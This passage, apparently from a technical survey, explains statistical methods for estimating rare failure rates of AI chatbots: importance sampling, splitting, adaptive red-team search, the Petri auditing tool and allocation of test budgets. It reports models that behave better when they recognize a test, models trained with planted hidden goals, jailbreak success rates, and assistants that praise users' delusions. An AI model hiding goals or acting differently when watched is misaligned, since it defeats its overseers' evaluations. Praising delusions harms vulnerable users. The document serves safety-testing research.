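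The test produced 26 failures, where random sampling would have produced two or three, and it measured the risky group's failure rate fairly well. But half of its conversations went to a group that accounts for only a fifth of the failures. If everyone else failed once in 100,000 conversations, nearly all failures would come from the risky group, and the same 1,000 tests would be as precise as about 17,500 random ones. The method therefore helps when the tester knows where most of the failures are, but can otherwise be less precise than random sampling.

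A common check is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. For weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it is approximately

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For all 1,000 tests in the table, this gives 510. That number is of limited use because it does not depend on which tests failed, and it would be the same in the case where the method works so well. Applying the formula to the failures alone is more informative. The 26 failures are equivalent to only 1.6 equally weighted ones. When failures are rare, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, or 80% here.

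### Why long histories break the method

With two groups there are only two weights, but a proposal that changes what happens throughout a history has a ratio for every turn, and the weight of the whole history is their product:

p(h)/q(h) = Π p(turn t | earlier turns) / q(turn t | earlier turns).

Multiplying the ratios means adding their logarithms. Suppose the logarithm of each turn's weight has a variance of 0.1, independently of the other turns. This is a mild distortion, since a typical turn is then only about a third more or less likely under the proposal than in real life. After T turns the variance is 0.1 × T. If the weights follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is bell-shaped), the effective share of a large sample is

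e^(−0.1T).

| Turns | Effective share of the sample | Histories needed for an effective sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 272 |
| 20 | 14% | 739 |
| 50 | 0.67% | 14,841 |
| 100 | 0.0045% | 2.2 million |

At 50 turns, about 1.3% of the histories carry half of the total weight. Reinforcement-learning researchers know this as the *curse of horizon*.

A tester might not notice the problem, because the formula for effective sample size uses only the weights of the sampled histories. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that a proposal can miss whole regions of failures while the observed weights look even. For example, a kind of history that makes up 1% of real use but only 0.01% of the proposal has a weight of 100. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of these histories. If 30% of them lead to failure, the tester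 will usually get an estimate that is 0.3 percentage points too low, along with a high effective sample size.

### Keeping the weights under control

The simplest remedy is to change only how conversations start. The tester draws risky profiles and starting states more often, perhaps using a summary like the one with 1,920 states, and then lets the simulated user and the assistant continue as usual. All the later ratios equal 1, so a 50-turn conversation has the same weight as a one-turn conversation that starts the same way. However, this does not help produce failures that depend on an unusual event late in the conversation.

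If the tester does want to steer the later turns, steering only the first few of them keeps more of the sample effective. With the variance above, steering five turns leaves 61% of the sample effective. Angell and colleagues do something similar within a single answer, drawing the opening words from the proposal and the rest from the original model.

Another remedy is to mix some ordinary sampling into the proposal:

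q_mix(h) = α · p(h) + (1 − α) · q(h).

With α = 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and at least 10% of a large sample is effective, compared with 0.67% for the 50-turn histories above. The mixture can also produce every history that occurs in real use. The tester should choose between p and q once per history, because choosing again at every turn would limit each turn's ratio to 10 but not the product of the ratios. The mixture doesn't make q better at finding failures, though. Any kind of failure that q misses will appear only in the tenth of the sample drawn from p, and as rarely there as in real use.

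A tester who is unsure how far to push the proposal can combine several proposals. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a mixture of proposals ranging from mild to strong, a technique physicists call *umbrella sampling*. Each case's weight is p divided by the average of the proposals' probabilities for that case, so the weight is moderate as long as one proposal covers the case well.

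### Splitting conversations in stages

*Splitting* avoids the ratios altogether. The tester breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, and copies the conversations that get past each one. If the failure F can happen only after stages A, B and C, in that order, then

P(F) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | B) · P(F | C).

A failure like the one Allan Brooks described has four steps: the user presents a grand theory (A), the assistant praises it (B), the user asks whether it is a delusion (C), and the assistant says it isn't (F). Suppose each step happens in a tenth of the conversations that reach the one before, so the whole sequence happens in 1 in 10,000. The tester starts 1,000 conversations, and about 100 reach A. The tester then continues ten copies of each from that point, about 100 of which reach B, and repeats the process for C and F. The estimated failure rate is the product of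 the four observed shares. Under ideal conditions, these 4,000 partial conversations give a relative standard error of 19%. Random sampling would need about 278,000 full conversations to match that.

Splitting works less well in practice because the copies aren't independent. If most of the surviving conversations descend from the same three grand theories, the tester has in effect tested only three theories. The stages also have to lead towards the failure. If a conversation is calm until one terrible answer, it passes through no stages, so splitting won't make it easier to find.

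Each copy has to start from exactly the same state. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which covers failures in communication networks, recommends saving everything the simulator needs to restart. For a chatbot, that means the conversation, the stored memories and the simulated user's instructions. A developer can copy these easily, but an outside tester may have no way to duplicate the memory of an ordinary account. The paper distinguishes stages fixed in advance from adaptive ones, in which the program repeatedly keeps a set share of the most advanced runs. Adaptive stages suit failures that can be scored for severity but have no obvious steps.

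### Rare outputs from random inputs

Most research on rare outputs of language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The paper studies how often a model's most likely next *token* (a word or piece of a word) is a particular one when the input is random. Wu and Hilton tested three very small models on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or scraps of computer code. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs per case. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

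The two importance-sampling methods did best. They oversampled inputs that make the target token likely, then weighted the results to match how often those inputs actually occur. Two other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal signals and extrapolated from it. They did less well, but still better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton note that any automated search for bad inputs can supply the samples for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights. Without the weights, a search can show that failures exist but not how common they are.

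Importance sampling has to find some failures, which can be impossible even when the probability of failure is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a code that looks random. The probability that the model outputs a chosen code can be estimated by treating the codes as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* returned to the same benchmark and found that for the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. An estimate of zero is also hard to score. For a true rate a and an estimate b, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

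a/b − ln(a/b) − 1.

The older scoring rule penalizes an estimate by 6.7 points if it is ten times too low and 1.4 points if it is ten times too high, but the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates using the true rates, which a real tester wouldn't have. The newer rule keeps the penalty for zero finite and lets the tester adjust how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

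That adjustment changed which method performed best. With roughly equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, a splitting method that works on the model's internal signals came first on two of the three models and tied on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, a method that tends to overestimate did better. A tester should therefore decide how bad an underestimate would be before choosing an estimator.

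### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. To show why this matters, they first tested 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around a model's safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when 10,000 answers to each request were drawn at random, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Many of these failures appeared only after thousands of draws.

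The larger figures depend heavily on the judge, a language model, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests with only safe answers would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The same error rate would distort the estimated probabilities less, because it could add only about 1 in 10,000 to each.

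Importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The comparison excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful, so it can't confirm the estimates for the rarest failures. A request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 of a harmful answer has a 37% chance of being excluded.

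The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk when users ask for the same thing in their own words. Better estimates for many prompts can still serve as inputs to worst-case forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

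Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rarer events by improving the proposal over many rounds. They tested over 300 rare events, mostly whether a particular token appears in a short text, because they could calculate the true probabilities of such events accurately. For 50-token texts written by GPT-2 Small, they looked at events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. Their method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while random sampling needed 92 million. Even counting the training of the proposal, their method was over 800 times more efficient.

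For more common events, the training used more compute than it saved. When the event was three words appearing in order with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times as much total compute as random sampling. In that series, it began to save compute only when the probability fell to somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. So random sampling is probably better for a tester who expects failures in one conversation in a thousand. The gains were also smaller for the larger of the two models, which has only 2.6 billion parameters, and nobody knows how well the method would work for a failure as vague as encouraging a delusion.

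### Reallocating effort without a proposal

Both of these methods need the model's weights, so most outside testers can't use them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting in which every word comes from the original model. The method generates many answers, pausing at several points to sort the partial answers into groups and give each group about the same number of continuations.

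Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and 20 of them look like they may become harmful. The program replaces those 20 with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and replaces the other 980 with 500 that share the remaining 0.98. It then continues the answers, and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of those that end up harmful. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the program groups the answers, though bad groups make it imprecise.

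In the main comparison, a small model wrote toxic stories from one prompt at a rate of about 1.24 in 100,000. The best way of grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as random sampling, and random groups were worse still. With the best grouping, the average over 40 runs was 1.29 in 100,000, but single runs typically differed from that average by 2.00 in 100,000, which is more than the estimate. The reference rate is also inexact because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million. The gain is modest, and the best groupings used the model's internal signals, so an outside tester would have to use something like the toxicity score.

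The method has a more practical advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until about 6.6 times as many stories counted as toxic, then re-scored their existing samples. Two proposal-based methods gave estimates around 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the original, narrower definition of failure. The weighted-ensemble estimates that used internal signals were within about 3% of the reference. Safety policies change often, so reusing samples this way could save a tester from repeating a large test.

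### Unknown histories and assumed shares

These experiments all estimate rare outputs for a fixed prompt or for inputs from a distribution that the researchers wrote down themselves. Testers who want a population failure rate have no such distribution. Real histories are private, and public logs such as WildChat contain few long ones. Even a company with every log couldn't calculate the probability of a particular year of conversations by counting, since that exact history has occurred at most once.

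Some work comes closer to the problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies staged sampling to prompts and answers of increasing severity, without access to the model's internals. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates a "fleet-level" probability of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, but the estimate depends on an assumed model of the threat. Angell and colleagues give a formula for whole conversations with a simulated user, but leave testing it to future work. The formula multiplies the weights of all the assistant's answers, so long conversations would run into the curse of horizon. It also takes the simulated user's behaviour as given, so any error in the simulation stays in the estimate.

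A tester can calculate exact weights only for a population of simulated users, whose traits a program draws with known probabilities. To apply the result to real people, the tester has to reweight it using an assumed share for each risky group. An error in that share changes the combined failure rate by the error times the gap between the groups' failure rates. A real shift in the mix of users would have the same effect. The table shows this for a risky group that fails 5% of the time.

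| Assumed share of the risky group | Estimate if everyone else fails 0.2% of the time | Estimate if everyone else fails 0.001% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.224% | 0.026% |
| 1% | 0.248% | 0.051% |
| 2% | 0.296% | 0.101% |
| 4% | 0.392% | 0.201% |

Doubling the share from 1% to 2% raises the estimate by about a fifth in the middle column and nearly doubles it in the last. Importance sampling helps most in the last column, because nearly all failures there come from the group that the tester has oversampled. A better proposal therefore makes the estimate depend more on the share, which may be little more than a guess.

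The standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, and more tests don't reduce it. If the true share could be anywhere from half to twice the assumed one, the failure rate in the last column is uncertain by the same factor. OpenAI's figures for users in crisis could easily be that far off. A tester should publish the failure rate for each group alongside the combined rate, so that anyone with better data on the users can recalculate the combined rate without running the tests again.

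## Searching automatically for histories that weaken safety

Importance sampling can oversample only the kinds of history that a tester already suspects. To find others, testers use *adaptive search*, automated testing in which earlier results decide which profile or message comes next. A program proposes a profile and a message, the assistant answers, and a judge scores the answer. The program then keeps, changes or drops the case and repeats the process. (Engineers who test vehicles use a similar method called adaptive stress testing.) Suppose a simulated widower talks to the assistant every night, and its answers become slightly more possessive whenever he mentions his sister. The program could keep that history and try versions in which he mentions her more often or has stopped seeing her.

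*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) describes a loop of this kind. The program takes a list of targets from an opening phrase. After each answer, a language model checks the exchange against the list and the earlier conversation and records any failures. The program then picks one of several strategies for the next message. It stops early only if every target is resolved and at least half of the allowed turns have been used.

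A yes-or-no score gives a search little guidance, because nearly every early case is a "no". In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) therefore scored answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) during the search and applied a yes-or-no criterion afterward.

### Four families of search

| Family | What it stores | What it optimizes | How it gets stuck |
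|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | A tree of partial conversations | The score of the most promising branches | It drops a branch that looks harmless early but would have failed later |
| Evolutionary search | A population of test cases | The scores of the cases that survive each round | The population turns into near-copies of one failure |
| Archive search | The worst case found in each cell of a grid, or a varied set of failures | Severity and variety together | It ignores differences that the grid or distance measure leaves out |
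| Model-guided search | A language model's notes or training | The score of the next case the model writes | Failures are too rare to give feedback, or the model clings to an early idea |

Sorokin and colleagues compared several of these methods. Each of their tests is a list of features, such as topic, politeness and typing errors, which a language model turns into a message. The evolutionary version combines the features of high-scoring tests, changes some features at random, and keeps the best 20 tests for the next round. Paglieri and colleagues evolved persona generators in a similar way. The archive versions also reward messages whose embeddings are far from those of earlier failures, and regularly replace some weaker tests with new ones. The table shows averages for safety questions put to six models.

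| Method | Failures found in two hours | Share of failure types in an equal-sized sample |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 207 | 50% |
| Evolutionary search with an archive (two versions) | 115–120 | 58–60% |
| Four-way combinations of features | 83 | 61% |
| Random testing | 77 | 65% |

Plain evolutionary search found the most failures, but they were the least varied. The last column compares equal numbers of failures from each method, so it can't show which method found the most types in two hours. Evolutionary search might still have found more types in total with its 207 failures than random testing did with its 77. Each test was also a single message, so the results don't show how well these methods search through histories.

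MAP-Elites, a common archive method, keeps one case per cell and replaces it only when it finds a worse failure in the same cell. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) applies it to models that grade reasoning, using five kinds of change at five strengths. It warns that filling those 25 cells doesn't cover every possible failure. For a chatbot, filling a grid of age by type of harm could likewise miss failures that depend on memory. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses 15,000 rounds of MAP-Elites to map whole regions of failure.

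In model-guided search, a language model guides the search using what it has learned from earlier results or from training. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write varied prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. This kind of training stalls when the behaviour is so rare that almost every attempt scores zero. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the research lab Transluce describes drawing answers from a separate proposal model to calculate a lower bound on the assistant's tendency to misbehave. That bound can rise before the assistant itself has misbehaved, so the search can use it to measure progress.

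### Whole conversation trees and sampled paths

A branching search has to drop most branches because their number at least doubles with every message. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis kept every branch for as long as was practical. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a user who kept pursuing the request. The program generated two messages at every step, down to depth 11, where the tree has 2^11 = 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and request.

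Because conversations in a tree share their early messages, one tree requires generating 4,094 messages, while 2,048 separate conversations of the same length would require 22,528. But a full tree to depth 101 would have about 2.5 × 10^30 paths, so for long conversations Salmani and Lewis sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request.

The assistants' first answers were safe 85–100% of the time, compared with 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. The test used only two requests and one automated judge, so these rates are weak evidence about other subjects.

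Even the full tree is a sample, because it contains only two of the many messages a model might write at each step. A reply with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 2% chance of appearing at each branching point. The paths also aren't independent. Each tree has only two first answers, so ten trees provide only 20 answers for estimating the first-turn failure rate. If all 20 are safe, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Separate conversations give more independent evidence per path, but a tree is better for studying what can follow from a particular start.

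Neither experiment was an adaptive search, because the program didn't use the scores to choose which branches to continue. That makes the results easier to interpret as averages under steady pressure. A search that continued only the worst branches would probably have found failures sooner, but its failure rate couldn't be interpreted as that kind of average.

### Petri

Weilnhammer and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, for SIM-VAIL. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tester supplies a *seed*, a short paragraph describing a scenario, such as a user in a manic episode. An auditor model creates the user, writes the assistant's background instructions, and converses with it for up to 30 turns by default. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another, so Petri combines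 branching with model-guided search. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behaviour, citing particular messages. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, lists over 170 ready-made seeds.

The current major version, Petri 3, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose release notes list versions up to 3.0.9. Version 3 separates the auditor from the assistant being tested, so a tester can connect a custom assistant, such as one with its own memory system. An add-on called Dish runs the assistant with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use.

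A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a realism filter, a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the assistant sees them. Together with more realistic seeds, the filter reduced signs that Claude models had recognized a test by a median of 47%, though Anthropic could count only cases in which a model's output stated that it was being tested. The changes also made some models miss the opportunities for misbehaviour that the auditor had placed in the scenario. The filter is off by default in version 3, so anyone simulating ordinary users should switch it on.

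### Simulated users with psychological networks

Petri's auditor makes up a user from a paragraph of text. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) instead represents a vulnerable user as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events. For example, fear may lead the user to avoid travel and therefore miss work.

SimAI has two models, both trained from Qwen3-8B, a small model. The Observer turns a profile into a network. The Actor plays the user, with some of the network's links hidden until something in the conversation triggers them. During training, the Observer reconstructs the network from the finished conversation, and the Actor is trained to favor conversations that allow a closer match. The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases, expanded to 18,576 examples by using GPT-5 and varying which links are hidden.

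To find out which parts helped, Li and colleagues kept the interview procedure fixed and added one part at a time.

| Version | Variety of meaning | Variety of behaviour | Match to profile | Realism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a profile | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| With a network from GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 3.9 |
| With a network from the Observer | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
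| With the Observer and the trained Actor | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 4.4 |

GPT-5 gave the realism scores and also helped create the training data, so its scores may be biased towards SimAI. The better evidence comes from 30 mental health professionals and trainees, who interviewed SimAI and three older patient simulators without knowing which was which. SimAI got the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and for resembling real people who seek help (4.47). It did worse at staying in role, scoring 3.87 against 4.47 for the best of the older simulators. In safety testing, a tester can't link a failure to a profile if the simulated user has drifted away from it.

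In the safety test, 42 simulated users talked to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in long conversations with prefilled histories. Claude had the lowest average risk and GPT-4o the highest. SimAI also automatically identified the prompt categories with the highest average risk for each model, and a search could explore these next. The failures included praise for a user's delusional reasoning and encouragement to act on it. But a prefilled history may contain answers that the tested assistant would never have given. The test also left out the three rival simulators, so it doesn't show whether the psychological networks expose more failures than ordinary profiles.

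### Keeping the finds relevant

The simplest way to keep a search relevant is to draw the profiles from the reference population and let the program change only the conversation. The tester can also penalize unnatural messages:

search score = severity − λ · surprise.

Surprise is the average of −log P over the words in the user's messages, where P is the probability of each word in its context under a model of real users. A larger λ keeps the messages more ordinary. However, people in a crisis often write in unusual ways, and a large λ would exclude messages like theirs. The tester can check for this by scoring real crisis conversations, and can lower λ if the penalty would rule out many of them.

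Next, the tester should rerun each failing case with fresh samples. Suppose a search runs 5,000 cases once each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The search will keep about five cases that failed by chance. If the tester reruns those five 20 times each, there is a 90% chance that none fails again. A case that really fails 30% of the time will fail in about six of 20 reruns. The tester should calculate the failure rate from the reruns alone, because the search kept the case only because it failed the first time.

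After the search finds a failure, the tester can make small changes to the case to see whether similar cases also fail. A profile with 12 traits of four values each has 36 neighbours that differ in one trait. Running each neighbour 20 times takes 720 conversations, or $7.20 at one cent each. If most neighbours also fail, the problem probably affects many real users. If none do, it may depend on one unusual combination of traits. The tester can also reword messages or change their order.

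This comparison works only if everything else stays the same. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor improvises the user's replies and background data differently on each run. This improvisation may itself change the result, so the tester should set those details in advance.

### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

A search's *success rate* is the share of its attempts, or of its goals, that end in a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this depends on the counting rule. An earlier study had reported 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method generated 392 answers per request and selected the one most likely to count as harmful, while the second generated one. If a request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer each time, the chance of at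 least one in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99^392 = 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no attack method, to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as harmful.

The choice of cases distorts the rate further. Suppose 2,000 of a search's 10,000 conversations fail, nearly all of them with close variants of one history. If that kind of history makes up one in a million real conversations and fails half the time, it adds only 0.00005 percentage points to the population failure rate, even though 20% of the search's conversations failed. Petri's scores have the same limitation. Anthropic says they are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds.

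When failures are rare, the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber them. An adaptive search makes this worse because it moves towards histories the judge scores as unsafe, even when the judge is wrong. People, or at least a second judge not used in the search, should therefore check the apparent failures.

### Planted failures

An unsuccessful search may mean that the assistant is safe or that the search is poor. To find out which, testers can deliberately build a failure into a model and see whether the search finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports such a check with a model trained to have a hidden goal. An automated investigator found the goal in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the figure to 42%. If the runs were independent, just four would include at least one success 43% of the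 time, so either the parallel runs made the same mistakes or the pooling step often missed a right answer.

If a search finds a certain kind of failure with probability d, and the tester believed beforehand that such a failure existed with probability π, an unsuccessful search lowers that belief to

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

| Chance of finding the failure | Belief that it exists, starting from 50% |
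|---|---|
| 13% | 47% |
| 42% | 37% |
| 95% | 5% |

A single unsuccessful run of that investigator would therefore hardly change a tester's mind.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours for such checks. Some tools that did well on their own did not help an automated investigator, so testers should check the whole search rather than its parts. The success rate also depended heavily on how the developers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a search that finds one kind of planted failure may miss another.

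To check a search over histories, a tester could build an assistant with a planted failure, such as discouraging other friendships only after a user has mentioned a death in three separate sessions. People who didn't design the search should plant the failures and make some harder to trigger than others. Even if the search finds all of 20 planted failures, its true chance of finding one like them could be as low as 86%. Natural failures may also be subtler than planted ones.

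### The dispute over adversarial users

Supporters of adversarial simulated users argue that ordinary sampling will miss dangerous histories that occur in real use. If a history occurs once in 10 million conversations and people hold 3 billion conversations a month, it will occur about 300 times a month. A random test of 10,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of including it even once.

Critics reply that simulated users may do things no real user would. Few people press the same request for a hundred messages, and SIM-VAIL's simulated users were instructed to draw out harmful responses. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users flattered more and disclosed more about themselves than real people did. Li and colleagues accept that SimAI's safety results depend on how valid the simulator is, and recommend comparing those results with expert role-play and, where ethical, real conversations.

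Much of this dispute depends on whether the unnatural part of a conversation causes the failure, which testers can check. Someone who works with vulnerable users can rewrite the implausible messages while keeping the same events, and the tester can rerun the conversation. If the assistant still fails, the original wording hardly matters. If it stops failing, the original conversation may still show how a malicious user could misuse the assistant, but it is poor evidence of danger to a vulnerable user.

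Adversarial search seems worth using even if many of the conversations it finds fail this check, because reviewing an unrealistic conversation does much less harm than missing a deadly one. But retraining an assistant on unchecked conversations could make it suspicious of ordinary people in distress, so developers should run the check first.

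## Dividing a fixed test budget among groups of users

A tester who wants to estimate failure rates has to decide how many conversations each group of users will get, whereas a search for bad histories can continue until the money runs out. Statisticians call the groups *strata* if they don't overlap and together make up the whole reference population. The best split for one use of the results can be close to the worst for another.

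### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Let W_g be group g's share of all users, p_g its true failure rate, r_g its observed failure rate, and n_g the number of conversations it gets, each with a different simulated user. The *stratified estimate* of the overall rate is the reweighted average from earlier, Σ W_g · r_g. Its variance, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = Σ W_g² · p_g(1 − p_g) / n_g, summed over all groups.

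The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that, for a fixed total number of tests, this variance is smallest when

n_g is proportional to W_g · √(p_g(1 − p_g)).

*Neyman allocation* gives each group a number of tests proportional to its size times the standard deviation of a single result in that group. Groups that are large or whose results are hard to predict therefore get more tests.

Suppose a product fails in 0.1% of conversations with 99% of its users and in 10% of conversations with the other 1%. The overall failure rate is 0.199%, and each group contributes about half of it. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 tests.

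| Allocation | Tests of the large group | Tests of the small group | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, small group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.044 points | 0.4 points |
| Proportional to size | 9,900 | 100 | 0.043 points | 3.0 points |
| Neyman | 9,125 | 875 | 0.034 points | 1.0 point |

Neyman allocation gives the small group about 9% of the tests, compared with 1% under proportional allocation. Proportional allocation would need about 16,000 tests to be as precise as Neyman allocation. Equal allocation is hardly better than ignoring the groups and drawing 10,000 users at random.

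Some groups also cost more to test, for example because clinicians have to read every conversation. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, adjust for this by dividing each group's number of conversations by the square root of its cost per conversation. A group that costs four times as much per conversation then gets half as many as it otherwise would, relative to the other groups.

### When the average is not the goal

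Neyman allocation is best only for estimating the overall rate. If the tester wants an equally precise estimate for each group, the split depends on how the tester defines "equally precise".

| Goal | Tests in proportion to | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise overall rate | W√(p(1 − p)) | 9,125 | 875 |
| Same error in percentage points for both groups | p(1 − p) | 110 | 9,890 |
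| Same error relative to each group's rate | (1 − p)/p | 9,911 | 89 |

Either of the last two rows could be described as fair to both groups, but one gives 99% of the tests to the small group and the other gives 99% to the large one. The second row is a poor plan here because 110 conversations with the large group would produce no failures about 90% of the time. An error of 0.3 percentage points is acceptable when estimating a failure rate of 10%, but too large to give a useful estimate of a 0.1% rate.

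A developer who promises that no group's failure rate is above 1% needs about 300 failure-free conversations from each group, whatever the group's size. Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimum quotas for a similar reason: a rule designed only for the average can give a small group very few tests, even if that group's safety matters a great deal. In the example, a quota that raises the small group from 875 tests to 1,500 increases the standard error of the overall rate by less than 2%.

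### Pilots that find no failures

Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the tester is trying to find. The tester can estimate them by running a small pilot in each group, then put the estimates into the formula, which statisticians call a *plug-in* rule. This rule can allocate tests badly when failures are rare, because a group with no failures in its pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero, and the formula gives it no more tests.

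With a pilot of 20 conversations per group, there is an 86% chance that the large group shows no failures while the small group shows at least one. In that case, the rule assigns the whole remaining budget to the small group, and the estimated overall failure rate is about 0.1%, half the true rate. The estimate's standard error will also look small, because the formula sets the large group's rate to exactly zero.

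TS-Neyman, the method that Morikawa and colleagues published in June 2026, treats each group's variance as uncertain. After the pilot, the program represents what it knows about each variance as a probability distribution, called a *posterior*, which is wide for a group with few tests. Before every new test, it draws one plausible variance s_g² for each group and calculates how much one more test would help if the draws were correct:

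W_g² · s_g² / [n_g(n_g + 1)].

The program tests the group with the highest drawn value, updates that group's posterior and draws again. A group with a clean pilot usually gets a low draw but sometimes a high one, so it keeps getting tests until there is good evidence that the group's variance is low.

Morikawa and colleagues tested TS-Neyman on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, using a classifier whose mistakes they already knew. They divided the comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence, with error rates from 2.1% to 31.2%. TS-Neyman's estimate had a squared error at most about 8% above that of the ideal allocation, which uses the true variances. A plug-in rule that always tested the most promising group had a squared error up to 34 times the ideal, and a two-stage plug-in rule had up to 16 times. In a simulated benchmark with error rates of 2% to 35%, TS-Neyman's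 squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal, while the worst plug-in result was 79 times the ideal.

The plug-in rules did worse relative to the ideal as the budget grew, probably because a group that the rule stops sampling after the pilot keeps its small sample however much the tester spends on the others. Equal allocation, which needs no pilot, was at most 21% worse than the ideal on the comments. So most of TS-Neyman's advantage over plug-in rules comes from not abandoning groups, which equal allocation also achieves with a much simpler plan.

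None of these groups had an error rate close to 1 in 1,000. At rates that low, the tester's starting assumptions affect the estimates for a long time. If the tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 20 clean conversations the estimated standard deviation for the large group is about 20%, six times the true value. This error is fairly harmless because it moves the split towards proportional allocation, but it delays most of the benefit.

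Pilot results from other groups can help estimate a group's variance. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (September 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pooled the pilot results of all the tasks in a benchmark to estimate how success rates vary from task to task. A task that succeeds in every pilot run then gets a variance that is low but above zero, because similar tasks do sometimes fail. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, allocating tests this way reduced the variance of the overall estimate by 12.8% to 33.6% compared with testing every task equally often, and it did better than a version of TS-Neyman adapted to the same problem. Allocating tests by the tasks' true variances would have reduced it by about 60%. The tasks were in mathematics, science and programming, so the gains for safety tests could be different.

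Shen and colleagues also show how to reuse the pilot without bias. Suppose a group fails 5% of the time, and a tester runs 20 pilot conversations, stops if none fails, and otherwise runs 180 more. The failure rate calculated from all the conversations will be 3.4% on average, because it stays at zero whenever the pilot happens to show no failures. To avoid this bias, the tester runs at least one fresh conversation in every group after the pilot, calculates separate estimates from the pilot and the fresh conversations, and combines them with weights fixed before the test began.

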